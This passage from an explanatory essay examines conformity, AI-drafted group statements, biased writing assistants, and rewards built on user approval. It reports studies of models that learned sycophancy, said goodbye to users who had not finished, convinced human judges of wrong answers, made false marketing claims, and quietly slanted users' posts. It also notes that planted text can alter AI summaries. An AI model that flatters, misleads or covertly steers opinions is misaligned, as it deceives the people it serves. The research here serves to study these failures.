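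In some groups, all the answers on one side came with versions of the same reason, while in others they came with three different reasons. This made no overall difference to how often people changed their minds. If people changed their minds mainly because of the reasons, three should have been more persuasive than one, unless one good reason was enough. The result fits informational conformity slightly better than persuasion by reasons, but the study had no condition in which people saw answers without reasons.

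### Whether people who agree are also more accurate

Defenders of group methods reply that people who change their minds often end up closer to the truth. In an experiment reported in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014), students twice estimated 16 quantities, such as the circumference of the Earth. Some worked alone throughout. Others chatted online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten after their first estimate, then gave their second privately.

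The students who worked alone did not become more accurate on any question. Those who discussed the questions improved significantly on 12 of the 16, both when their pay depended on their own accuracy and when it depended on the group's. With individual pay, the typical error for the Earth's circumference fell from 20,500 miles to about 7,100. In both pay conditions, estimates also moved closer together on at least 13 questions, so on at least one question the students agreed more without becoming significantly more accurate.

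Sackman's dark room does not explain these gains, but neither do they show that arguments persuaded anyone. To explain how discussion helps, Gürçay and colleagues propose a model that contains no arguments:

second estimate = (c/n) × own first estimate + (1 − c/n) × group median

Here n is the size of the group and c is the number of people the person expects to do worse. Suppose someone in a group of ten estimates that the world's tallest building is 1,000 feet tall, expects four others to do worse, and sees a median of 2,000 feet. The model predicts a second estimate of 1,600 feet. The correct answer at the time was 2,723 feet, so this person would become more accurate through informational conformity alone.

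Researchers disagree about whether showing people statistics about their group's estimates, without reasons, is enough to improve accuracy. As Gürçay and colleagues recount, Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that people who saw these statistics were no more accurate than people who saw nothing. A 2005 study by Rowe and colleagues found that either statistics or arguments improved accuracy, and a 1974 study by Best found that statistics with reasons did better than statistics alone.

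Bolger and Wright say that a Delphi group improves when the people far from the truth change their opinions more than the people close to it, and they recommend feeding back detailed reasons to make this more likely. This standard of improvement requires a correct answer, so it works for a building's height, and perhaps for the effect of cameras on break-ins, but not for Edith's objection to being filmed.

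### Agreement among AI advisers

People may also conform to a group of AI systems. In a Japanese-language online experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to make 50 predictions each. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want a second meeting. They made an initial prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, then made a final prediction. The table shows how often people who initially disagreed with the majority of five advisers switched to the majority's answer.

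| How the five advisers split | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

One dissenting adviser made a large difference to the predictions about reoffending and dating, but the smaller drop for income was not statistically significant. A dissenter also helped participants keep a correct initial answer when most of a three-adviser panel was wrong. They kept it 60 to 75% of the time if one adviser dissented, but only 21 to 42% of the time if all three agreed.

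Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because the advisers were more accurate when they agreed. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the switching to a mixture of vote-counting and social conformity. Counting votes to find the likelier answer is already conformity in the informational sense, and there is little sign that participants also conformed in the normative sense. On average, they rated the pressure they felt from the advisers between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Giving the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone did not change how often people switched on average. In some groups, people who felt more pressure or thought the AI more intelligent switched more often, but only three of 18 such correlations were significant, and about one would be expected by chance.

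Persuasion is harder to rule out. The advisers were simple prediction programs, each accurate 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote an explanation for every prediction. A unanimous panel therefore gave people both more votes and more arguments for one answer.

### A description game with AI players

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI systems that took part as ordinary members of a group. In each of 40 rounds, the 24 players formed random pairs, and each wrote one sentence describing the same abstract figure, made of geometric pieces. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were, and they earned more money for higher scores. Players knew that a partner might be an AI.

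The researchers measured how similar everyone's descriptions were in the last round. The score was 0.70 in an all-human group and about 0.75 with three AI players (12.5% of the group). It was lower with eight AI players (0.53) and 12 (0.59), but 0.73 with 18 (75% of the group). The groups with three and 18 AI players converged about equally, but on different content. The descriptions were also rated on how much they compared the figure to something in the real world. The mostly human group, which used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", scored 0.80. The mostly AI group scored 0.05 and used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

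The AI players described the figure in similar ways from the start and changed their wording less than the people did, so when there were enough AI players, the people adopted their wording. In a questionnaire afterwards, people in the mostly AI group agreed less with their group's final description than people in the mostly human group did with theirs. The people in the mostly AI group had converged on a text they did not particularly endorse, which the similarity score alone would not show.

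The AI players were peers with no drafting or mediating role, so the game does not show what happens when one AI writes a statement for everybody. The mostly AI group had only six humans. Judging by the number of participants, there also appears to have been only one group for each share of AI players, and even two all-human groups might settle on different kinds of description by chance. Players also had a financial reason to copy their partners. Someone could write "triangle" to earn a higher score without thinking it the better description or caring what the partner thinks of them.

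### Experiments that separate the explanations

The organisers of a validation loop control what each person sees, so they could learn more than these studies show. Five tests would help explain Edith's change from 2 to 5.

| Test | If Carmen's comment persuaded her | If she took the majority as evidence | If she wanted to fit in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the vote total | Still rates it 5 | Rating falls | Rating falls |
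| Report a false total, with most people against | Still rates it 5 | Rating falls | Rating falls |
| Ask again privately, weeks later | Still rates it 5 | Probably still rates it 5 | Rating falls |
| Ask for her reason | Mentions the next town | Mentions how many people agreed | May give a reason she does not hold |
| Offer a rival draft, equally popular, that adds cameras in residential streets | Rejects it, since the comment was only about a square | Accepts it | Accepts it |

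Hiding the total is the easiest of these to arrange, since the organisers only need to choose at random who sees it. *Patient participation in Delphi surveys to develop core outcome sets* describes a partial version from medical research, which compared participants who saw only their own group's scores with participants who saw every group's scores. Seeing the other groups' scores increased consensus. Even with the total hidden, an AI-written draft may reveal the majority's view. The Habermas Machine's controls tested the effect of reading other people's opinions, but not the effect of knowing how many people accepted a statement.

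False feedback gives clearer results, but a council should not lie to residents about a live vote. It could instead put the draft to several panels of ten, whose votes will differ by chance, and tell each resident how a randomly chosen panel voted. Bolger and colleagues' experiment also used real answers, but the researchers selected them to contradict each participant.

A private retest after a delay mainly detects normative conformity. If Edith only wanted to avoid holding up her neighbours, she has no reason to keep up the pretence a month later on an anonymous form. But a lasting change does not prove that reasons persuaded her. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* cites work by Levitan and Verhulst in which people's political attitudes stayed changed after they faced a unanimous opposing group, even though there was no discussion. Organisers should also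 retest residents who never saw the vote, because opinions can drift for other reasons.

People's own explanations are the easiest evidence to collect and the least reliable. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *'Vicarious thinking' was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, collected 2,298 reasons that patients and health professionals gave for changing their scores in surveys about which outcomes cancer researchers should measure. The most common reason was having had time to reflect, with 482 responses. Another 424 responses cited what the researchers call vicarious thinking, and 291 of these attributed it to seeing other people's scores. Some revision would therefore probably happen without any feedback. But few people are likely to write that they gave in, and people in the choice-blindness experiments readily justified answers they had never given.

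A more revealing test may be to change the evidence and see whether the rating changes too. If Edith relied on Carmen's comment, her rating should fall when she learns that the square in the next town has since emptied. If she relied on the majority, the news should affect her rating less, at least until her neighbours react to it.

None of the five tests is conclusive, but organisers can combine them. Suppose the council finds 400 residents who rated the draft 2 and assigns them at random to four groups. All of them rate the same draft again, anonymously, and these are the average ratings:

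| | No vote total | Told that 80% accept |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Carmen's comment | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The comment adds 1.2 points and the total adds 0.6, so the comment accounts for two thirds of the rise from 2.0 to 3.8. The group that saw neither did not change, so thinking again has no effect in this example. The council could then repeat the experiment with residents' names on the forms. If the total adds 1.0 point instead of 0.6, the extra 0.4 is probably normative.

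Even this design would not show whether the comment was a good reason. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a study of debates between AI agents, includes conditions that would help. It compares how GPT-4o responds when other agents state only a position, add a bare assertion, add text that does not help to solve the problem, or give plausible but wrong reasoning. It also has a control in which an agent reconsiders without hearing from others. An experiment with people could use the same conditions, because a resident who finds a false report about the next town as convincing as a true one is not conforming but has not learned anything about cameras.

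### Reflection before discussion

If people think through their position before hearing from others, they may have less need to rely on the majority. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to encourage this with 1,173 people in the United States. Each participant read about one of three policies, one of which was police use of live facial recognition in public places. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew or were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The researchers had told the chatbot to stay neutral and not push anyone to change their mind. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and a third group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text in groups of three.

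The main outcome was the quality of the discussion, measured by an index of how well people justify their positions, how they treat counterarguments and whether they look for common ground. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected in writing. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. The AI model that had run the reflection chats also scored the messages. People checked a sample of 108 messages and found the scores reliable, but the model might still have given higher scores to participants who had picked up its way of arguing.

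The trial did not measure conformity. It did not vary what people knew about others' votes or ask them again after a delay. It did record when people changed their minds, on a seven-point scale of support for the policy:

| Before the discussion | Changed their rating beforehand | Average change during the discussion | Narrowing of the gap between a group's most extreme members |
|---|---|---|---|
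| Chatbot | 30.1% | 0.55 points | 0.56 points |
| Written reflection | 23.0% | Not reported | 0.45 points |
| Video | 17.4% | 0.70 points | 0.37 points |

People who had used the chatbot changed their opinions more before they heard from their group and less afterwards. By the end, opinions in all three conditions had moved in the same direction and by about the same total amount, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on average, so the chatbot does not seem to have steered people towards one side. People cannot conform to a group before they know what it thinks, so the larger early change among chatbot users is the best sign in the trial that reflection might help.

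The last column is harder to interpret. Members of the chatbot groups changed their opinions less during the discussion, yet ended up closer together, so more of the change was probably towards one another. They may have understood the other side's reasons better. But they also reported more empathy for their opponents than people who had reflected in writing, so they may have conceded points out of kindness. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking participants for their opinions again in private a month later.

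## The drafter's influence over what people accept

Even a resident who has thought carefully about cameras votes on a text that somebody else wrote. Suppose Asha, Bill and Carmen would accept cameras with any time limit on recordings, and Dan would prefer a limit of 14 days but accept any up to 60. Drafts with limits of 14, 30 and 60 days would each pass with four votes out of five, so the drafter decides which limit the town gets. This is agenda power, the influence that comes from choosing which proposals people vote on and in what order.

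The order of proposals matters most when majority preferences form a cycle, but the choice of proposals matters in any loop of acceptance and revision. Users of the Habermas Machine never see the drafts that lose its simulated elections. The organisers also decide what kind of text the system looks for. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that they could use the same machine to highlight where a group disagrees instead of writing a consensus statement.

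### Emphasis and omission

An AI system can influence a group just by repeating some of what its members say. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, the largest shift was a drop in the share given to the Global Fund for Women, which was smaller with either type of AI facilitator than with none. Judging by the transcripts, this may have happened because the facilitators often restated an unusual split that one member had proposed. Restating it may have made the split look more reasonable and given the others a number to start from.

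This analysis was exploratory, but the p-values were below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with comparisons across nine charities and two types of facilitator. It is less certain how the facilitators shifted the money, because the researchers did not vary which proposals the facilitators repeated. Participants also reported more trust in the process when the facilitators shifted the money, so trust is a poor sign that a facilitator is neutral.

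In another experiment on group decisions, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an AI facilitator mainly affected what information entered the discussion, not how the group used it. A drafter that summarises opinions similarly influences the discussion by what it leaves out. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and tested summaries by 18 language models. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* adds that such summaries are sensitive to the order of the contributions, so the space Edith's objection gets could depend on when she submitted it.

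The Habermas Machine gave minority opinions at least their proportional weight, so AI drafting doesn't always under-represent them. But a vote is a poor way to detect under-representation, because only Edith knows that her objection is missing from what looks to the other residents like a clear and reasonable text.

### How a small slant adds up

Drafts can also change what people want. Suppose residents would keep recordings for 10 days on average, and every draft proposes 30. After reading each draft, everyone moves 5% of the way from their current opinion towards 30. The share of the original gap that remains after n rounds is

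0.95ⁿ

About half the gap is gone after 14 rounds (51% remains after 13 rounds and 49% after 14), and the average resident then wants to keep recordings for 20 days. The first draft moved the average by only one day, which few people would notice.

The calculation assumes that the draft never changes in response to the group. The table compares this with two kinds of responsive drafting. Residents still move 5% of the way towards each draft.

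| What the drafter proposes | Average after 14 rounds | After 45 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30 days | 20.2 days | 28.0 days | 30 days |
| The group's current average, moved a fifth of the way towards 30 | 12.6 days | 17.3 days | 30 days |
| 30 days at first, then a fifth of the way closer to the group's average each round | 13.9 days | 14.0 days | 14 days |

A drafter that follows the group but keeps a slant towards 30 takes 69 rounds to move the group halfway to 30. The group still reaches 30 eventually, because the slant persists. If the drafter instead moves away from its own position as it learns what people want, the group moves only a fifth of the way.

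Few validation loops run for 14 rounds. After five rounds, even the draft that never changes would have closed only 23% of the gap. A small slant matters more where people read AI-written text every day, or where one system drafts statements for the same community for years.

### AI editing on a social network

The calculation also assumes that people have no lasting attachment to their original opinions. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, use a model without this assumption. People on a social network read one another's posts after an AI system has edited them:

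x_i(t + 1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) × Σ_j W_ij f(x_j(t))

f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν

The opinions and weights work as in the averaging model described earlier, except that each person also keeps some weight on their original opinion. This weight, λ_i, is the person's stubbornness. The function f gives the opinion that readers see after editing. The AI pulls every opinion towards ν, more strongly when m is smaller.

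Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that opinions settle in this model. They compare the final shift in the average opinion with the "one-off bias", the average change from editing everyone's original opinion once. If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, the final shift equals the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In the recordings example, a 5% pull from 10 days towards 30 has a one-off bias of one day. The average eventually shifts by 2.1 days with a stubbornness of 0.3, and by 6.2 days with a stubbornness of 0.1. As stubbornness approaches zero, the shift approaches the full 20 days, as it did with the unchanging draft. With a stubbornness of 0.5, the shift is slightly smaller than the one-off bias, so a network does not always amplify a slant.

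The researchers tested whether real models have such slants by asking nine language models from five families to improve human-written posts or turn arguments into posts. The texts covered 13 contested topics, and the researchers told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). All the models shifted opinions in a consistent direction on at least some topics. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism.

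A model's stated opinions do not reliably predict these shifts. The correlation between the two was only 0.41, and on atheism the models gave favourable answers when asked directly but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction.

The researchers put the measured slants into a simulation of about 80,000 Twitter users. When 60% of users had Gemma edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when people were not stubborn and the AI favoured a minority almost as large as the majority. The network was real, but the opinions, stubbornness and AI use were simulated, so 8.9 is not an estimate of what happens on Twitter. It is also a multiple of the bias, so the shift may still be small if the bias is tiny.

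### Experiments with biased writing assistants

Experiments with people provide better evidence that AI text can change opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. Those participants ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone.

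About 30% of the participants who wrote with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions still shifted. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less. New information therefore cannot fully explain the shift, and something about writing with the assistant also seems to matter. People may infer their opinions from what they have just written.

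The second experiment used GPT-4 and four other topics, including the death penalty. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. People with the biased assistant again shifted towards its position, while the control group did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning may have to appear beside the suggested text. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

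The researchers instructed these assistants to be biased and measured opinions soon after the task, so the size and duration of the effect in ordinary use are unknown. The group that read a list is the closer comparison for a validation loop where people write their own opinions before they see a draft. The risk may be higher if the loop's software helps people write their opinions or criticisms.

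Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested ordinary assistants that had not been deliberately biased. They asked 1,501 people in Britain to write paragraphs on political proposals, then had Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT write a version from each person's rating, notes or paragraph. Participants could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but did so only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI's version to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those cases, they said this was because it expressed their opinion better.

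Readers who did not know which texts involved AI rated writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales, when they read the AI versions. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, disclaimers about such effects did not reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred the AI version.

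These writers were the best available judges of their own opinions, yet most approved a text that gave strangers a different impression of those opinions. A resident who approves a group statement has a harder task because the statement must represent several people.

### Validators who overstate their views

People can also try to influence the drafter. A resident who wants recordings kept for 40 days might ask for 60, hoping to raise the number in the statement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) warns that the Habermas Machine relies on sincere input and that a very extreme opinion might influence it more than other opinions do, although other members' criticisms could correct this.

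*Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses how people exaggerate when a platform averages their reports. Everyone wants the result to be close to their own opinion, but lying carries a penalty, such as effort, discomfort or damage to their reputation. Suppose five residents with equal influence want 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 days. The honest average is 30. If the penalty is the same for all of them, they all exaggerate their distance from the average by the same factor. With a penalty of 0.2 in the model's units, they double that distance and report 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, which leaves the average at 30.

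If only the resident who wants 40 days is willing to exaggerate, that resident reports 48.3 and the average rises to 31.7. In general, exaggeration shifts the result by

Σ K_i (θ_i − θ̄) / (1 + K)

Here θ_i is person i's true opinion and θ̄ is the honest result. With only one channel for reports, K_i is the square of the person's influence divided by their penalty for lying, and K is the sum of everyone's K_i. The distortions cancel when people's ability to manipulate the result, relative to their influence, is unrelated to their opinions. That may be roughly true of unorganised residents, but it is unlikely if a camera company asks its employees to take part.

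Even when the distortions cancel out, the town looks more divided than it is. The reports range from 10 to 50 days, twice the true spread, so a drafter might look for a compromise in a conflict that is partly invented.

Collecting opinions through several channels can help, because the distortion from lying grows with the square of the liar's influence in each channel. If the council gives equal weight to an online form and a public meeting, and the penalty for lying is the same in both, the lone exaggerator can raise the average only to 30.9. But if the form is anonymous and the penalty there is a quarter as large, the average rises to 32.0, which is worse than with a single channel.

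A different rule can remove the incentive. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) calls a procedure strategyproof if nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. The median is strategyproof when people choose a single number and each wants the result as close as possible to their ideal. The resident who wants 40 days cannot raise the median of 30 by asking for 400. *The Alignment Game* (2025) proves that truthful reporting is also at least as good as lying in one model of repeated curation by two parties.

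A language model that turns paragraphs into a statement follows no such simple rule, so researchers have to test how it responds. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,947 discussions in which AI agents, each representing an invented person, divided a budget among four priorities while another model wrote the drafts. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, spoke later or stated the person's preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers also helped, but less than giving the true ones.

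That last result is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that a person with a clear request has little reason to inflate it. The advantage of long messages and stubbornness is more worrying, because it would favor whichever side had more time to write or was better at instructing its agents. In a related study with 746 people, 80% were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

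As *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* warns, text that someone plants in the input can also alter an AI-written summary.

### Evidence on the safeguards

Using AI drafters from several companies is probably weak protection against bias. On 18 of Röttger and colleagues' 20 main scales, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT all distorted readers' impressions in the same direction, and no two models had significant effects in opposite directions. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found largely similar slants across model families, so drafts from different models may agree because the models share a bias. Giving the drafters opposing instructions looks more promising, because Tsirtsis and colleagues could weaken or even reverse the slant on abortion by telling a model to take a more conservative viewpoint. The organisers would still have to decide which viewpoints to include.

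Organisers can also link each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck argues that people should be able to trace a summary back to the evidence and challenge how it represents them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes software that would match clauses to contributions, then remove a contribution and regenerate the text to see what changes. If the 14-day limit disappears when the software removes Dan's criticism, his criticism probably influenced the draft. Because language models can give different answers to the same prompt, the software would have to compare many drafts written with and without his criticism.

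Participants could also ask what their own contribution had influenced, which would help Edith discover an omission. They could challenge at least three clauses per round. The proposal is a blueprint without experimental results, and the right to challenge a clause only helps people who notice a problem. The low rate of editing in the writing experiments suggests that many would not notice.

Letting people put their own drafts on the ballot limits the agenda power of the drafter, who can no longer keep a popular alternative out of the vote. If Dan can submit the 14-day version, the drafter's 60-day version has to beat it. But people often prefer AI writing, even to their own, so Dan's text might lose because it is less polished. Organisers could have the same AI polish every draft, though this might introduce the slant they were trying to avoid. They could instead ask people to vote on the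 disputed detail, such as the number of days, separately from the wording.

Showing only statements that participants wrote avoids AI wording, but someone still has to choose which ones. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) gives an example in which software must pick seven representative opinions. Two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy a basic rule of proportional representation, in which case the other five can be chosen freely. Balanced justified representation, the condition described earlier for slates, leaves less discretion.

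Publishing prompts has the best evidence behind it, at least as a way to find deliberate choices. X publishes the instructions for a feature in which Grok explains a post, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could test them line by line. They collected 1,170 claims that Grok made in response to 78 posts on abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. The researchers traced the difference to an instruction to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without that instruction, the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

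The posts dated from 2016 and covered one topic, but the audit shows how outsiders can find the effect of a single sentence in a published prompt. A published prompt is less useful when the slant comes from the model itself. The models that edited posts were instructed to preserve the writer's meaning, and anyone reading those instructions would have thought them fair. Röttger and colleagues also instructed the models to preserve the writer's position, but this did not significantly reduce the extremity that the edits added.

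A more successful approach used software that generated several versions and picked the one it predicted would stay closest to the writer's own position. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the AI's text to their own in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, probably because the new versions also sounded less confident and clear. A validation loop that keeps whichever text people like best could therefore discard the more faithful one. To guard against this, organisers could ask outside readers to infer the group's position from each draft, then compare their answers with what members said before drafting began.

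## Training AI models on what people accept

A loop that keeps whichever text people like best affects one statement at a time. Developers can also use acceptances to change the model that writes the drafts, so that everything it writes later is closer to what people accepted before. They can either turn the acceptances into a reward, which is a number the model is trained to increase, or turn accepted statements into written rules for the model.

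### Acceptance as a reward

People cannot rate the huge number of answers a model writes during training, so developers usually build a second model to stand in for them:

1. People rate or compare a sample of the model's answers.
2. The developers train a reward model to predict those judgements from the text.
3. The language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

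The third step is called reinforcement learning. The small model that ranks drafts for the Habermas Machine predicts people's judgements in much the same way.

Training a language model on predicted acceptance can go wrong in two ways. The reward model may predict acceptance badly, so the language model learns to write texts that score well but that people would reject. Or the reward model may predict acceptance correctly, but people accept the texts for reasons other than their quality. The second problem is harder to notice because people do accept more of the texts.

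### Hearts on a chatbot's answers

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such a reward on users of Meta's chatbot, who can add a heart to an answer they love. Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, counting every answer without a heart as negative, although most users had probably never considered adding one. Even so, across ten versions of the chatbot that had not trained on hearts, the correlation between the reward model's predicted score and the actual change in hearts was 0.95.

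They then trained three versions of Llama 3, Meta's language model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but the reward for hearts had a different weight in each. Each user got one of the three at random.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
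| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is from about 100 hearts per 100,000 answers to 128. The 9.7% figure was only just statistically significant by the usual test. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, which the researchers trained on expert annotators' judgements.

People often add a heart as they end a conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The training picked up this pattern. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one that gave hearts more weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished.

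As predicted, users gave these versions more hearts, but the prediction was a poor guide to quality. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was bad at telling factual answers from false ones, and that it sometimes penalized justified refusals because users rarely give refusals a heart. Some of the extra hearts may still reflect real satisfaction, since the largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, where users may want a warmer tone.

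### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with a similar signal. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is the term researchers use for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

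The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Because the company changed several things at once, neither account can establish how much the ratings contributed.

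Before the release, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update on the strength of the users' response. Both the training and the testing relied partly on approval, so the testing was weakest at catching the faults that the training was most likely to cause. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let doubts like those of the expert testers block a release.

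It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is sensible, since someone who enjoys being told to quit their job may feel differently a month later. But long-term satisfaction may be hard to build into a reward. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, such as whether a user keeps coming back, are much harder to predict from a single answer than hearts are. Users may also keep coming back because they enjoy the flattery.

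### Wrong answers that convince people

Models trained on human approval can learn to make wrong answers convincing, as well as to flatter. The best-known experiment on this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), used models that are now old. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used human-feedback methods to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

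The judges had little time and would presumably have caught more errors with an hour per program. But most validators are in a hurry too. A contributor on X who spends a minute and a half on a note works more like these judges than like a professional fact-checker.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) later reported a similar effect in models trained to win over simulated audiences of customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22% more disinformation. The models did this even though the researchers had told them to stay truthful. Language models played the audiences, so the exact figures are weak evidence about real customers. But the experiment does show that rewarding models for approval can lead them to make false claims that nobody asked for.

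In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. The researchers did not train a reward model on those ratings, but one trained that way would favour the flattering answers. If developers train each new model on users' approval of the previous model's flattery, the errors can feed back into later models, as in the lock-in hypothesis.

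### Rewarding support across groups

Heart and thumbs ratings come from whoever happened to be using the chatbot. In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed a different reward, in a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. The reward model would predict how several kinds of user would each rate a fact-checking note. Software would combine these predictions into the note's expected intercept, the part of X's formula that measures support across viewpoints, and the drafting model would be trained to write notes with higher expected intercepts.

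X's parent company has since built part of this. The Community Writer uses a version of Grok further trained on Community Notes data, including what people had found helpful. The model that filters its drafts for helpfulness was trained similarly. A note needs support from people with different viewpoints to earn helpful status, so both models can learn something about bridging without predicting the ratings of separate groups. Miller and colleagues do not describe a training reward based on such predictions, so that part appears to remain a proposal.

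After the program submits a note, its deletion model uses the number of raters at each end of X's viewpoint scale, and in the middle, who have rated the note helpful. This affects which notes are kept but doesn't change how Grok writes them.

It is also unclear how much the extra training helped, because Miller and colleagues compare the whole program, including its filters, with other writers. They could better isolate the effect of training by comparing the trained model's notes with those by ordinary Grok, which the program may also submit on a random 10% of posts. However, both notes must first pass the filters, so this comparison would miss any difference among the rejected drafts.

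Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, also call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback, but their community is scientists and the feedback is citations. They trained one model on about 720,000 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations, then used its judgements to reward another model for proposing research ideas. The reward does not require support from scientists who usually disagree, so an idea can score well by appealing to one large school of thought.

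### Whether a cross-group reward cures flattery

Suppose the council trains a drafter on residents' ratings, and the drafter can add a flattering sentence to a plain summary of the evidence on cameras. These are the shares of each camp that would accept the result:

| Text | Supporters of cameras | Opponents | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
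| Adds that supporters rightly put safety first | 90% | 40% | 65% | 40% |
| Adds that both sides have thought deeply about this | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A reward based on the average gives the second text a higher score than the plain one. A reward based on the lower figure does not, so it removes the incentive to flatter one camp at the other's expense. But both rewards give the third text a higher score. X's formula behaves similarly, because wording that charms everyone equally raises a note's intercept just as a good source does.

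A cross-group reward could do more in private conversations. If Edith asks a chatbot about cameras and it praises her concern for privacy, she may give it a thumbs-up. Asha wouldn't be flattered by the same answer and might notice that it left out the break-ins. But ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contain only Edith's view, so developers would need people to rate answers to other people's questions.

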